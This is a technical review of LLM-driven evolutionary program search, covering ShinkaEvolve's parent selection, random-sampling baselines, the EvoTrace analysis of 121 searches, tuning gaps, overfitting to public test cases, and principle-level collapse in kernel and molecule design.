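ShinkaEvolve aims to get similar results with far fewer samples. Lange and colleagues used it to pack 26 circles and beat AlphaEvolve's result by about 0.0001 with only 150 samples. It needs fewer samples partly because of how it picks parents and partly because of how it filters out repeats.

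Its main rule for picking parents weighs a program's score against the number of children it has already had. If program $i$ has score $F_i$ and $N_i$ children, and $m$ is the median score, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda (F_i - m)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + N_i}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the score matters. In the toy packing run from the start of this account, the design that led to the final result scored 0.720 and had no children before step 4. The leading two-row design scored 0.833 and had one child, which was invalid. The starting program scored 0.500 and had two children.

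| Design before step 4 | Score factor ($\lambda = 10$) | Children factor | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rows | 0.76 | 1/2 | 41% |
| Large circle in the middle | 0.50 | 1 | 55% |
| Starting program | 0.10 | 1/3 | 4% |

The useful design has a 55% chance of being selected, compared with 27% under the ranking rule with $\alpha = 1$. A leading program that has had nine children keeps only a tenth of its weight, so the search gradually moves on to other programs. This gives new, unrefined programs some of the protection they lacked in the MathWorks contests.

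ShinkaEvolve also checks each new program for novelty before running it. An embedding model turns the code into a list of numbers, so that similar code gets similar lists, and the system compares this list with those of the other programs on the island. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.95, the system uses a language model to check whether the new program is meaningfully different, and rejects the program without evaluating it if it is not. This filter should catch chains that alternate between two versions of a program. It could still let through an old idea written as different code, because embeddings reflect the code's text as well as what the code does.

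Lange and colleagues tested both features on circle packing. Hill-climbing, which always edits the best program, improved quickly and then plateaued, while the weighted rule kept improving. Always starting from the initial program, without feedback, did worst. Rejecting near-copies helped substantially, and a second check by a language model added only a little. Choosing among several language models based on their past success also helped.

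ShinkaEvolve needed few samples partly because its default prompt for this problem contains hints. The prompt gives the best known score, recommends placing circles at corners and edges, and names a suitable numerical optimiser, SLSQP. The winning program used both the placement and the optimiser, but it also had features that the prompt did not mention, such as a spiral starting arrangement.

In another test, ShinkaEvolve started from strong programs that another AI agent had written for ten programming contests. It improved them by about 2.3% on average but stayed close to their original algorithms, even where much larger gains seemed possible, judging by top human solutions. Lange and colleagues suspect that the search depended too heavily on its starting programs. A strong starting program can thus narrow a search, and islands that start from the same program all share this limitation.

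### The challenge from random sampling

Gideoni and colleagues doubt that this machinery helps much. Their two baselines, independent sampling and a richer one that shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs, were competitive with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems. The problems all came from AlphaEvolve's tests, so the baselines can also be compared with its published results. With only $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve on two problems and the richer baseline did so on four, compared with three for ShinkaEvolve.

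The pattern held on other kinds of task:

- On ten programming contests, with 50 programs per method, each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.
- On ten machine learning competitions, with 24 hours per method, the richer baseline matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six. Independent sampling did so on only two.
- On a task that involved designing ways for a small model to answer competition mathematics questions, ShinkaEvolve's design and one from independent sampling were about equally good. The evaluations were so noisy that every search method picked a design worse than a simple majority vote.

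The machine learning competitions suggest that seeing earlier programs helps. Selecting them by score may matter less, because the richer baseline did well when it chose at random among the programs that ran. In Henrich's model, by contrast, all progress depends on copying the best. A language model can apparently learn something useful from a mediocre program, perhaps because it can identify the program's faults.

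Other comparisons also found little difference between search systems. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports a test of OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve on one prediction task. The programs they produced scored between 0.852 and 0.862 on new data, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The kissing number problem in 11 dimensions is the clearest exception. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while both baselines reached only 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. On its first try, the model usually lists the spheres directly instead of extending known arrangements, so Gideoni and colleagues expected methods that build on earlier programs to do better. AlphaEvolve's own test without evolution supports this expectation. But ShinkaEvolve did worse than independent sampling, so an archive alone is not enough. AlphaEvolve probably also had a much larger budget and more expert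 knowledge, and nobody has separated their effects from that of the search method.

The most obvious objection to this challenge is that the budgets may be too small. A $20 run may end before an archive becomes useful, and the Heilbronn results of Oved and colleagues show that some tasks benefit from long refinement. Gideoni and colleagues reply that their budgets are at least as large as usual for such tests. They also cite later work on formal proofs by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple evolutionary method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

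FunSearch's results are compatible with these findings if the value of an archive depends on the model and the task. FunSearch used a small model that, according to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, made only marginal improvements to existing programs. Such a model needs many steps to make substantial progress. A stronger model can often write a nearly optimal program in one attempt, leaving little for later steps to improve. On this view, accumulation matters most when the best design is well beyond what the model can produce in one attempt.

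### Changing the problem instead of the search

When most search methods reach the same result, a better formulation of the problem can help more than a better search. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on the uncertainty inequality, a problem from Fourier analysis where the goal is to minimise a bound. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines had all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482, a further gain about 20 times as large as the first.

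The FunSearch team achieved something similar by narrowing the search to symmetric sets, so a larger space is not always better. In both cases, people understood the problem well enough to change what the loop searched. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months on this kind of work, finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

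It may be possible to automate or standardise some of this work. In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets have the model write three smaller parts instead of one program that produces a complete solution. The parts create a starting point, improve it locally and disturb it when progress stops. A fixed procedure applies them repeatedly, so the model no longer has to design the whole search strategy, but people have again decided what form a good solution should take.

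The models of cultural evolution leave out this kind of change. They describe how a population climbs towards the best design in a given space, and most design loops also search within a given space. A loop can therefore converge benignly on the best design its formulation allows, even when a slightly different formulation would allow a much better one.

### Training the model during the search

In all the systems so far, the model's weights stay fixed, and only the programs in its prompt change. ThetaEvolve, which *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes as a reinforcement learning framework, and TTT-Discover (2026) also train the model during the search. Training changes the mutation operator itself by making the model more likely to produce the kinds of programs that have scored well. Suppose a model proposes design B once for every 999 times it proposes A, and each reward for B doubles those odds.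 After ten rewards, the odds are 1,024 to 999, and the model proposes B about half the time. An archive could store B after its first appearance but would not change the model's general preference for A. However, training cannot reward a design that has never appeared, and rewarding improved versions of A may make B even rarer. If all islands use the same trained model, this narrowing would affect them all, and restarting an island would not undo it. Training during the search could therefore make innovations accumulate faster but also make premature convergence more likely.

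### Selecting for diversity

Several newer systems try to prevent the search from narrowing. *PACEvolve* names three ways long searches fail. Earlier experiments in the prompt can bias new proposals, the search can get stuck near one solution, and parallel searches can fail to use one another's progress. FunSearch's knockout islands are an example of the last problem.

When a system calls a model several times with similar prompts, many of the answers are nearly the same because no call has access to the others' output. To avoid this, *TurboEvolve* (2026) asks for several distinct programs in a single call and adjusts their number for each island during the run. In terms of Henrich's model, this should raise the effective population size without more calls, provided the programs differ in ways that matter and not only in wording. *QDEvo* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) stores algorithms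 with different embeddings in an archive without a size limit and treats diversity as a goal alongside performance.

*VendiEvolve* measures the diversity of the whole population without having to label each program's principle. Its name refers to the Vendi score, which extends the effective number to items that are partly similar. To calculate it, we put the similarities between all $n$ programs in a table, divide by $n$, and find the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, which add up to 1. The score is

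$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

For two programs with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The Vendi score is 2 for two unrelated programs and 1 for two identical ones. It is about 1.12 at a similarity of 0.95, the threshold for ShinkaEvolve's second check, and about 1.75 at 0.5. A threshold filter checks each pair separately, so it can accept a hundred programs that are all moderately alike, even though the Vendi score of that population would stay low.

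VendiEvolve uses its diversity signals to detect collapse and to keep distinct programs in the prompts for later mutations. This improved the final result on circle packing and preserved useful intermediate structures in 3D object design. However, circle packing is a weak test because independent sampling already reaches 2.632, so matching the best known packing adds only about 0.15%. The kissing number problem would be a harder test, since independent sampling placed only 438 spheres, compared with 593 for AlphaEvolve.

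## What 121 recorded program searches kept and discarded

A winning program may owe its score to a new algorithm, to better constants in an old one, or to a quirk of the test cases, and the final score does not show which. To tell these apart, Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 searches in a dataset called EvoTrace. The searches covered four frameworks, five language models and 16 tasks, and produced 10,672 different programs. Six tasks are mathematical, including circle packing and the Heilbronn problem. The other ten are past programming contests from the ALE-Bench Lite collection.

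The frameworks include OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX, which changes its own search strategy during a run, and GEPA, which has the model write down lessons from its results to guide later changes. Every run lasted 100 steps, whereas AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of attempts, so the findings describe only the early part of a long search. This matters because experiments by Oved and colleagues, cited in *Lineage Is Memory* (2026), found that the ranking of search strategies can reverse as the budget grows.

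### Rerunning a recorded step

For every program, EvoTrace stores the full code, the parent, the prompt, the evaluator's output and everything needed to rerun the evaluator. Researchers can return to any step of a search and change one thing using *EvoReplay*, software released by Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues. It can resend a saved prompt, swap the model, remove the history from the prompt or retune a stored program. Researchers can use these replays to test whether a score that rose after an edit would probably have risen anyway, which they can't tell from an ordinary log.

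Pelleriti and colleagues replayed 36 steps that they call breakthroughs by sending each step's saved prompt to a model ten times. In the median case, every reply ran and passed the evaluator, none matched the original program exactly, and the replayed score was 76% of the original. They conclude that rerunning the prompt broadly reproduces the gain but not the program.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because 76% is a share of the child's total score, not of its gain over the parent. If a parent scores 2.60 on circle packing and its child scores 2.63, a replay with 76% of the child's score gets about 2.00, far below the parent. In one case, on an autocorrelation inequality, the replays reached 96% of the original score, but Pelleriti and colleagues classify them as a return to the parent. Some shortfall is also expected, since a step counts as a breakthrough only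 if its result was unusually good, and new samples from the same prompt will tend to score lower.

In another case, on circle packing, the replays matched the original score almost exactly. The saved prompt was enough to reproduce the advance, and the particular program was one of many that would have worked. How often this happens is unclear, because the median does not separate reliable advances from lucky ones.

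### Why winning lineages are short

A median of six edits between the starting program and the winner on the mathematical tasks, and four on the contests, seems like very little inheritance for a run of 100 steps, but a simple calculation suggests that it is normal. If each new program takes its parent at random from all the earlier ones, the program written at step $k$ is on average this many edits from the start:

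$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{k} \approx \ln k + 0.58.$$

The typical mathematical run found its best program about three quarters of the way through, and the typical contest run about halfway. The formula gives 4.9 edits at step 75 and 4.5 at step 50, close to the observed six for mathematical runs and four for contest runs. The short lineages therefore result mostly from drawing parents from a growing archive, and are not evidence that inheritance failed. Lineages would grow only slowly in longer runs, reaching about 7.5 edits at step 1,000.

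Pelleriti and colleagues say most of the budget went to dead branches. This may overstate the waste, because a parent link records only the program that the model edited, not other programs in the prompt that it may have borrowed from.

Even a short lineage can contain real progress. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a search for better reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. The starting algorithm scored 47.8, and the best score rose to 49.9 after one edit, 50.9 after three and 52.5 after four. The best algorithm descended from one that scored 44.2, below the starting point, while a sibling that scored 47.3 led to nothing better than 48.4. A loop that kept only its best program would have discarded the 44.2 algorithm and the lineage that led to 52.5.

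Scores were still useful for choosing parents in that search. Each round kept three parents, and the highest-scoring one produced the strongest descendant in 10 of 21 rounds, compared with seven expected by chance. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) presents a system that also considers how well a program's descendants have done, so a promising lineage loses budget once its descendants stop improving. On Cloudcast, the data transfer task, the system's best score ended 22% above the best of its four starting programs. Since the later programs far outnumbered those four, some of that gain would have come from the extra attempts alone.

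### Which edits improve a program

Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort every edit into one or more of nine types. The most common type was a change to numerical constants, but three rarer types were the most likely to raise the score:

| Type of edit | Example | Number of edits | Odds ratio for a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing a software library | Importing JAX and Optax to optimise by gradients | 104 | 3.58 |
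| Making the same computation cheaper | Replacing a full sort with a partial one | 464 | 1.61 |
| Changing the architecture | Replacing a scan over many graph sizes with a formula | 1,075 | 1.55 |

The odds are the number of edits that raised the score divided by the number that did not. The odds ratio is the odds for one type of edit divided by the odds for all other edits. If other edits succeed 20% of the time, a type with a ratio of 1.55 succeeds about 28% of the time, and a type with a ratio of 3.58 succeeds about 47% of the time.

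The odds ratio counts any improvement on the parent, however poor the parent was, so it doesn't show that loops should change architectures more and constants less. Changes to constants were 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score for the run as among all edits. Pelleriti and colleagues don't list architectural changes among the types overrepresented in these record-setting edits. A new architecture can greatly improve a weak program without beating the leader, whereas even a small improvement to the leader sets a record. Tweaks took the lead more often than leaps in the human contests for much the same reason.

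The labels add further uncertainty. About two thirds of the edits have more than one label, so a new architecture often appears in the same edit as new constants, and both are credited with the result. One of the researchers labelled 200 edits from three runs without seeing the model's labels, and chose exactly the same set of labels as the model for 74.5% of them. Agreement was poor for software libraries, the type of edit with the highest odds ratio.

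### How much tuning alone can achieve

A program consists of a structure $s$, such as an annealing routine, and a set of constants $\theta$, such as its starting temperature and number of restarts. On the mathematical tasks, the best program's constants multiplied during the median run, to 1.7 times their initial number, while its code grew to only 1.33 times its initial length. Pelleriti and colleagues therefore asked how much of a run's progress came from better constants. They took a program from the middle of a run, froze its structure and tuned only its constants. If $f_{\text{evo}}$ is the best score of the whole run, the tuning gap is

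$$\Delta(s) = f_{\text{evo}} - \max_{\theta} f(s(\theta)).$$

A large positive gap means the search found something that tuning this structure could not. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning one intermediate program did at least as well as the full search.

The test has three steps:

1. A language model reads the program once and lists up to eight constants worth tuning, with a range for each.
2. A script moves these constants into a block of parameters at the top of the program.
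3. An optimiser tries 24 settings. The first eight are random. The other 16 come from Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting.

Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs tested, left eight unchanged and lowered the scores of six. Pelleriti and colleagues also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best score of the whole run, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, a search on the Heilbronn problem reached 0.521 after 100 steps, but tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

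An ordinary optimiser could thus have produced most of the late gains in these runs, with one call to a language model instead of dozens. These gains still count as accumulation in a weak sense, because the tuning depends on a structure that earlier steps produced. The test does not show that a run could skip those steps, since the tuned programs had already inherited their results. With only 15 comparisons, the true share of cases in which an optimiser would be enough could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Longer searches on harder problems may also depend more on new structures.

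Other work supports the view that language models are poor at tuning. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine methods 24 hours each to improve the training of a small language model, starting from a prediction error of about 0.991. TPE, a classical optimiser, reduced the error to 0.977, and random search reduced it to 0.987. A language model agent restricted to the same 14 settings only reached 0.990. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 that could also rewrite the training code matched TPE. Combining Claude Opus 4.6 with CMA-ES, another classical optimiser, gave the best result, 0.974.

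Poor tuning can also cost a search its best ideas. Gallego (2026), in *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization*, points out that a loop normally scores a new structure with whatever constants the model guessed. Let $F$ be a structure's score with its best constants and $L$ the amount it loses with the guessed ones. The loop then rejects a better structure A in favour of B whenever

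$$L_A - L_B > F_A - F_B.$$

In Cleanup, a simulated game in which agents have to share the work of keeping a river clean, one policy scored −0.10 with the constants the language model guessed, the worst of all the proposals, and 0.58 after tuning, the best. A search without tuning discarded it and reached only 0.48. In Gallego's method, the language model writes the program's structure and leaves gaps for the numbers, which CMA-ES fills before the loop decides what to keep. This cut costs from $213 to $169 on the hardest version of Cloudcast. But the method uses about 100 evaluations per proposal, so it suits tasks where running a program takes far fewer resources than writing one. *TIDE* (2026) describes a similar system, in which tuned programs often beat the next untuned ones the model wrote.

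Separate tuning therefore gives new structures a fairer test. Without it, a loop may appear to converge on the best structure when it has only converged on the best-tuned one.

### Gains that disappear on private tests

The contests have two sets of test cases. The search sees its scores on the public cases, while the official result depends on private ones. A program can therefore overfit, meaning that it improves on the public cases and gets worse on the private ones. Pelleriti and colleagues checked 30 contest runs for this by comparing the starting program with the final one:

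| Framework | Runs checked | Both scores improved | Public score rose, private score fell | Private score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Only nine of the 30 runs made progress that held up, and another nine made the program worse by the official measure. Six of those nine losses were small, at most 200 rating points. But in one contest OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. With so few runs per framework, the table is weak evidence of which is safest.

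Lange and colleagues found no significant overfitting when they ran ShinkaEvolve on the same ten contests. They took the five programs with the highest public scores and picked the one that did best on the private cases. The average result was 1,927.0, only slightly above the 1,923.5 they got by picking the program with the top public score. However, this check would miss any overfitting shared by all five programs, and such shared overfitting is likely if the programs descend from the same ancestor.

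The contests had room for improvement even though private scores stayed flat. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that revises its own search procedure, and the agent's average private score was 20.5% higher than EvoX's. A loop that selects on public scores will keep features that help only on the public cases. Exact copying passes these on as reliably as useful features, so it is an advantage only if the evaluator rewards the useful ones.

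### Deleted code that comes back

Searches often restore code that they have deleted. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the lines added by each edit with the lines that earlier edits in the same lineage had removed. In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched a removed line, usually about five steps after its removal, and this share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. In one Heilbronn run, an edit changed the cooling rate of an annealing routine from 0.99992 to 0.99988. Later edits restored the old value after four steps, removed it after another four, and restored it again five steps after that.

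The 30% figure overstates how much deleted code returns. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the matches as byte-for-byte identical, but according to their appendix, the rate also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. Part of the rise over time is automatic, because a run begins with no deleted lines to match and the stock of deleted lines can only grow.

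How the model edits also affects the pattern. On one contest, 20% of the code that a DeepSeek model changed with search-and-replace edits repeated deleted code with different numbers, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program. A rewrite changes many more lines, which probably explains part of the difference.

These results may mean that a loop can store code exactly and still lose knowledge of what has been tried. Old programs may still be in the archive, but the prompt includes only the parent and a few others. If three earlier edits tried a value and dropped it, the parent's code contains no record of this. The loop then resembles the human chains studied by Derex and colleagues, which passed on successful recipes but not failed combinations.

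That reading is plausible, but the line counts alone are not enough to establish it. Restoring a line may be the right way to undo a bad edit, and a constant that hurt one version may help another after the surrounding code has changed. The model may also tend to generate the old line whether or not it helps. The unscored chains of Gurkan and colleagues don't rule this out, because those models also had no access to their earlier attempts. But the paraphrasing cycles Wang and colleagues observed continued even when the model was given its previous version, which suggests that such a tendency is the cause.

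If forgetting were the main problem, a memory of past attempts should help a lot. *SEDIMA* (Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) added such a memory to OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. After each evaluation, a language model writes a short note on why the edit helped or failed, and the system puts advice based on relevant notes into later prompts. On the ten ALE-Bench Lite contests, with 100 steps per run, a memory filled with notes from other problems raised the average private score by 6.6%. A memory that started empty, and so held only lessons from the current run, scored 1,114, about 2% more than the 1,094 for runs without memory in a separate experiment. Notes picked at random gave almost half of that 2% gain. The memory also required extra model calls, which the comparison does not count.

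Within 100 steps, a record of the run's own attempts seems to help little, and experience from other problems helps more. This may be partly because models use such a record poorly. Ferreira and colleagues tested two versions of a method built on a mid-sized model. Both had access to every earlier trial, including those that had crashed because they ran out of memory, yet 48% and 61% of their trials still crashed, compared with 56% for random settings and 11% for TPE. When Claude Opus 4.6 edited the code directly, only 5% of trials crashed, so a stronger model may avoid much of this problem.

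Showing the model its past trials can even do harm. In *PACEvolve*, most searches for a physical equation got stuck when the prompt included summaries of past trials. The researchers suspect that the summaries led the model to propose similar ideas, but they did not test that explanation separately. A direct test for cycling would replay the same saved steps with and without a list of deleted lines and count how many deleted lines come back.

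The alternative is to enforce the memory outside the model. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest a filter that takes deleted code into account when it judges whether a program is new. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) proposes a shared bank of failed hypotheses and abandoned methods. Research agents must consult it before each experiment and accept or reject each relevant record. A filter would work whether the model repeated an attempt because it had forgotten it or because it preferred it. But the filter would have to let through discarded ideas that deserve a second try. The bank at least allows for this, since an agent could reject a record and try the idea again.

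## When narrowing the search helps and when it harms

A loop that keeps restoring code it has deleted is searching a small area. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether such a narrow search is a problem. In one, the most successful language models concentrated on a small region and steadily improved their solutions there, and novelty did not improve the final result. In the other, most runs narrowed to one or two design ideas and ended with results far worse than known solutions.

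### Steady improvement predicts success better than novelty

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models as mutation operators in the same simple loop. The eight tasks involved finding short tours through 30 or 60 cities, writing prompts for summarising or simplifying text, finding equations for two oscillating systems, and designing rules for packing items into bins. Each model ran twice on each task, for 30 generations each time, producing about 72,000 candidates in total. On each task, all models started from the same population.

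A run's breakthrough rate is the share of generations that set a new best score. A candidate's novelty is its distance from the most similar earlier candidate. For tours, distance is the share of city-to-city links that differ, so two tours of 30 cities that have 27 links in common are 0.1 apart. The researchers also measured each model's zero-shot score, which is the best of 12 answers it gave without any evolution.

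| Predictor of the final result | Standardised coefficient | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average novelty | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.1% |
| Novelty in the first generation | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.2% |
| Zero-shot score | 0.32 | 10% |
| Breakthrough rate | 0.45 | 20% |

A coefficient of 0.45 means that a model with a breakthrough rate one standard deviation above average had a final score 0.45 standard deviations above average. The search itself can matter a lot. Mistral-24B ranked seventh of the 15 models on zero-shot scores, well behind GPT-4o, but had the highest average score after evolution.

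Part of the link between breakthroughs and results is arithmetic. All models start a task from the same score, and the final score equals that starting score plus the number of breakthroughs times their average size. A model with more breakthroughs must therefore end higher unless its breakthroughs are smaller on average, so the breakthrough rate describes a good run more than it explains why the run was good.

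The local refinement rate, the share of valid children that beat their parents, comes closer to explaining the results. Models that made larger changes to their parents got worse results, but this effect disappeared once the analysis included the refinement rate. Larger changes apparently hurt because they are less likely to improve on the parent.

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by letting a second model, with a similar zero-shot score but a lower refinement rate, write some of the children. The more children it wrote, the worse the results became on the 60-city tours and on bin packing. The effect on summarisation prompts was weaker and less consistent. This experiment is better evidence than the correlations, although the two models may also have differed in other ways.

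### When novelty helped

Novelty did help under some conditions, which depended on how the candidates in a generation were spread out. Zhang and colleagues measured this with spatial entropy. Let $K(x_i, x_j)$ be close to 1 for two similar candidates and close to 0 for two unrelated ones. The crowding around candidate $i$ is $g_i = \sum_j K(x_i, x_j)$, its share of all crowding is $q_i = g_i / \sum_k g_k$, and the entropy is

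$$H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i.$$

In their statistical model, one standard deviation of extra novelty changes the chance of a breakthrough in the same generation by $0.070 - 0.090\,s$ standard deviations, where $s$ is how far the spatial entropy lies above its average. The effect is 0.16 at $s = -1$, falls to zero at $s = 0.78$, and is slightly negative above that. The researchers conclude that novelty helps only while the search stays local.

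However, the formula does not quite measure how local a search is, because it gives ten nearly identical candidates the same entropy as ten unrelated ones. In both cases, each candidate has a tenth of the crowding, which gives the maximum entropy of $\ln 10 = 2.30$. Five nearly identical candidates plus five unrelated ones get 2.06. Low entropy therefore indicates a cluster with some outliers, so the result may mean that novelty helps when most candidates stay close together while a few differ.

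New ideas also had little time to lead to better results. The loop drew parents only from the top 20% of a population of at most 40, so a new idea that scored poorly at first had no descendants. And the models belong to older generations, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.

### Varied code that follows a single idea

The second study, by Ran and colleagues, separates the choice of a principle from the work done within it. Given the history $H_t$ of a run, the next candidate $x$ comes from the mixture

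$$q(x \mid H_t) = \sum_p P(p \mid H_t)\, q(x \mid p, H_t).$$

In effect, the loop picks a principle $p$ with probability $P(p \mid H_t)$ and then writes a candidate that follows it. If $P$ concentrates on one principle, the candidates can keep changing while the idea behind them stays the same, which the researchers call principle-level collapse.

Since $P$ is not observable, they rely on the test described at the start of this account, in which strong support for collapse requires a large gap, few principles and an early plateau. Limited support usually means a large gap and only one of the other two signs. The cut-offs depend on the task:

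| | Molecules | Code for graphics processors (kernels) | Choosing nodes to monitor a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for a principle | Scaffold | Way of organising the computation (route) | Nodes that the best sets contain |
| Large gap | Best score below 4.3, when the best known is 4.699 | At least twice the expert's running time | At least twice the reference error |
| Few principles | At most 3 effective scaffolds in the top 50 | At most 2 effective routes in the fastest 10 | At most 32 effective nodes in the top 50 sets |
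| Plateau | Later gains of at most 0.01 | Later gains close at most 10% of the remaining gap | Later gains cut the error by at most 1% |

Of 161 runs, 126 (78.3%) showed support for collapse and 89 (55.3%) showed strong support. These percentages exclude 50 runs on two control tasks where a large gap was unlikely. Including them would lower the share with strong support to 42%. The figures therefore apply to this set of tasks and don't estimate how often design loops fail in general.

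Kernels show most clearly that many candidates can share one principle. In the attention step, a language model reads stored data about all the earlier words. A simple approach has one program read the data from beginning to end. The expert approach splits the data into chunks, processes them in parallel and merges the results. Dozens of kernels can use the first approach with different block sizes and memory layouts without any of them using the second.

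Across four newer models, the ten fastest kernels in a run followed only 1.03 to 1.14 effective routes on average, but the code still varied. For three of the models, 55% to 72% of the five-token sequences in a pair of kernels appeared in only one of the two. Claude Sonnet 5's kernels were more alike, with 31% appearing in only one. Someone who monitored only the text of the code would have missed the narrowing in most of these runs.

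The loop's new proposals were narrow in nearly as many runs as its fastest kernels were. When the test used the 20 most recent valid kernels instead of the ten fastest, it counted 46 runs as collapsed, compared with 49. Measuring only the ten fastest could exaggerate the effect, because a route that is much faster than the rest will fill the top ten even when the loop spends half its attempts elsewhere.

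A more serious limitation is that nearly every kernel run narrowed, whether or not it succeeded. With the four newer models, 79 of 80 runs ended with at most two effective routes, and 15 of those 79 produced code that took at most twice as long as the expert's. On one attention task, Sonnet 5 ended with 1.2 effective routes and code that took 24% less time than the expert's, while GPT-5.4 ended with a single route and code that took 28 times as long. Narrowing therefore cannot explain why one run succeeds and another fails. That depends on which route the run settles on and how well the model can implement it.

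### New routes that start out slow

A loop can miss a better route because the model never proposes it or because the loop drops it too soon. To look for the second problem, Ran and colleagues examined all 186 routes that appeared after a run's first one in the 80 runs. For each, they compared the speed of the first kernel on the new route with that of the best kernel so far and counted how many more kernels the loop wrote on that route.

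| First kernel on the new route | Appearances | Routes never tried again | Median number of further kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than the best so far | 73 | 3% | 59 |
| Up to twice as slow | 69 | 23% | 5 |
| More than twice as slow | 44 | 36% | 1 |

Late arrival does not explain the pattern, since it also holds among routes that appeared with at least 50 attempts left.

Five attempts may be too few to judge a new route. Suppose the route initially takes twice as long to run as the leader, and each further attempt cuts its running time by 5%. After five attempts it still takes 1.55 times as long, and it needs 14 to overtake a leader that doesn't improve. A search that stops after five attempts could therefore discard a route that would eventually have been much faster than the leader.

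The expert's route appeared 18 times in this way, and 16 times its first kernel was slower than the current best. In one run, the first kernel took almost four times as long as the current best, but after 63 further attempts the route took a third less time than the expert's code. In another, the route appeared at attempt 127, took 2.3 times as long as the current best and was not tried again. The route's best kernel took at least four times as long as the expert's in the four cases with six or fewer further attempts, and at most 3.6 times as long in the other 14.

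These are associations, and the causation could also run the other way. A model that writes a poor first version of a route may be unable to improve it, in which case dropping the route is sensible. The 18 cases also come from several tasks of different difficulty. An experiment could settle the question by giving randomly chosen new routes a fixed number of extra attempts. The idea is still plausible because people in the MathWorks contests also neglected approaches that did not take the lead at once.

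Failure to propose a route is probably just as important. Sonnet 5 accounted for 16 of the 18 appearances of the expert's route, and DeepSeek V4 Flash for the other two. In the 40 runs with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B, the loop never switched to that route, so better protection for new routes would not have helped those runs. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) attributes similar narrowing in kernel design to the model's prior, but presents this as an interpretation. Gurkan and colleagues, whose chains converged without any scores, suspect that selection sometimes masks this tendency instead of preventing it.

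A loop's written memory can narrow the search further. ExLLM, the main optimiser in these experiments, keeps a summary of lessons from earlier attempts. One task was to choose five nodes of a 217-node network whose average state tracks that of the whole network. In one run, the summary included an instruction to use only eight particular nodes, which allow just 56 of the 3.8 billion possible sets of five.

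### Narrowing around a good design

The two control tasks show that the same signs can appear in a successful search. On the first, the RMSNorm routine, nearly all runs narrowed but produced code more than twice as fast as the expert's. On the second, the loop has to choose four nodes to monitor in a social network of 62 dolphins. There are only 557,845 possible sets, so a computer can check them all and find the true optimum.

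On the dolphin network, all 25 runs ended near the optimum. PiEvo's best sets had errors at most 4.4% above the optimum, and one was exactly optimal. For each of the four models used with ExLLM, the average error was within 5% of the optimum. On average, the runs stopped improving with 58% to 79% of their budget left, and their best sets drew on a small group of nodes, so without the reference solution these runs would look much like collapsed ones.

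The dolphin result is the more conclusive of the two controls because no better solution exists. On RMSNorm, a design faster than the one that beat the expert may still exist. It is also uncertain whether a collapse was harmful, because a known solution shows that improvement was possible but not that this model could have achieved it with the remaining budget.

### Adding variety to the proposals

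An obvious response to a plateau is to make the proposals more varied. Ran and colleagues tried several ways of doing this on the molecule task, each in place from the start of the run:

| Version | Runs with strong support for collapse | Average best score | Final number of effective scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ExLLM, four models | 16 of 20 | 4.03 | 1.9 |
| A tenth of proposals made without a parent | 14 of 20 | 4.05 | 2.4 |
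| Higher temperature, three models | 8 of 15 | 4.09 | 1.8 |
| Web and database search | 9 of 20 | 4.11 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash together | 4 of 5 | 4.17 | 1.3 |
| MCCE, which combines several models and trains one during the search | 0 of 5 | 4.29 | 1.7 |

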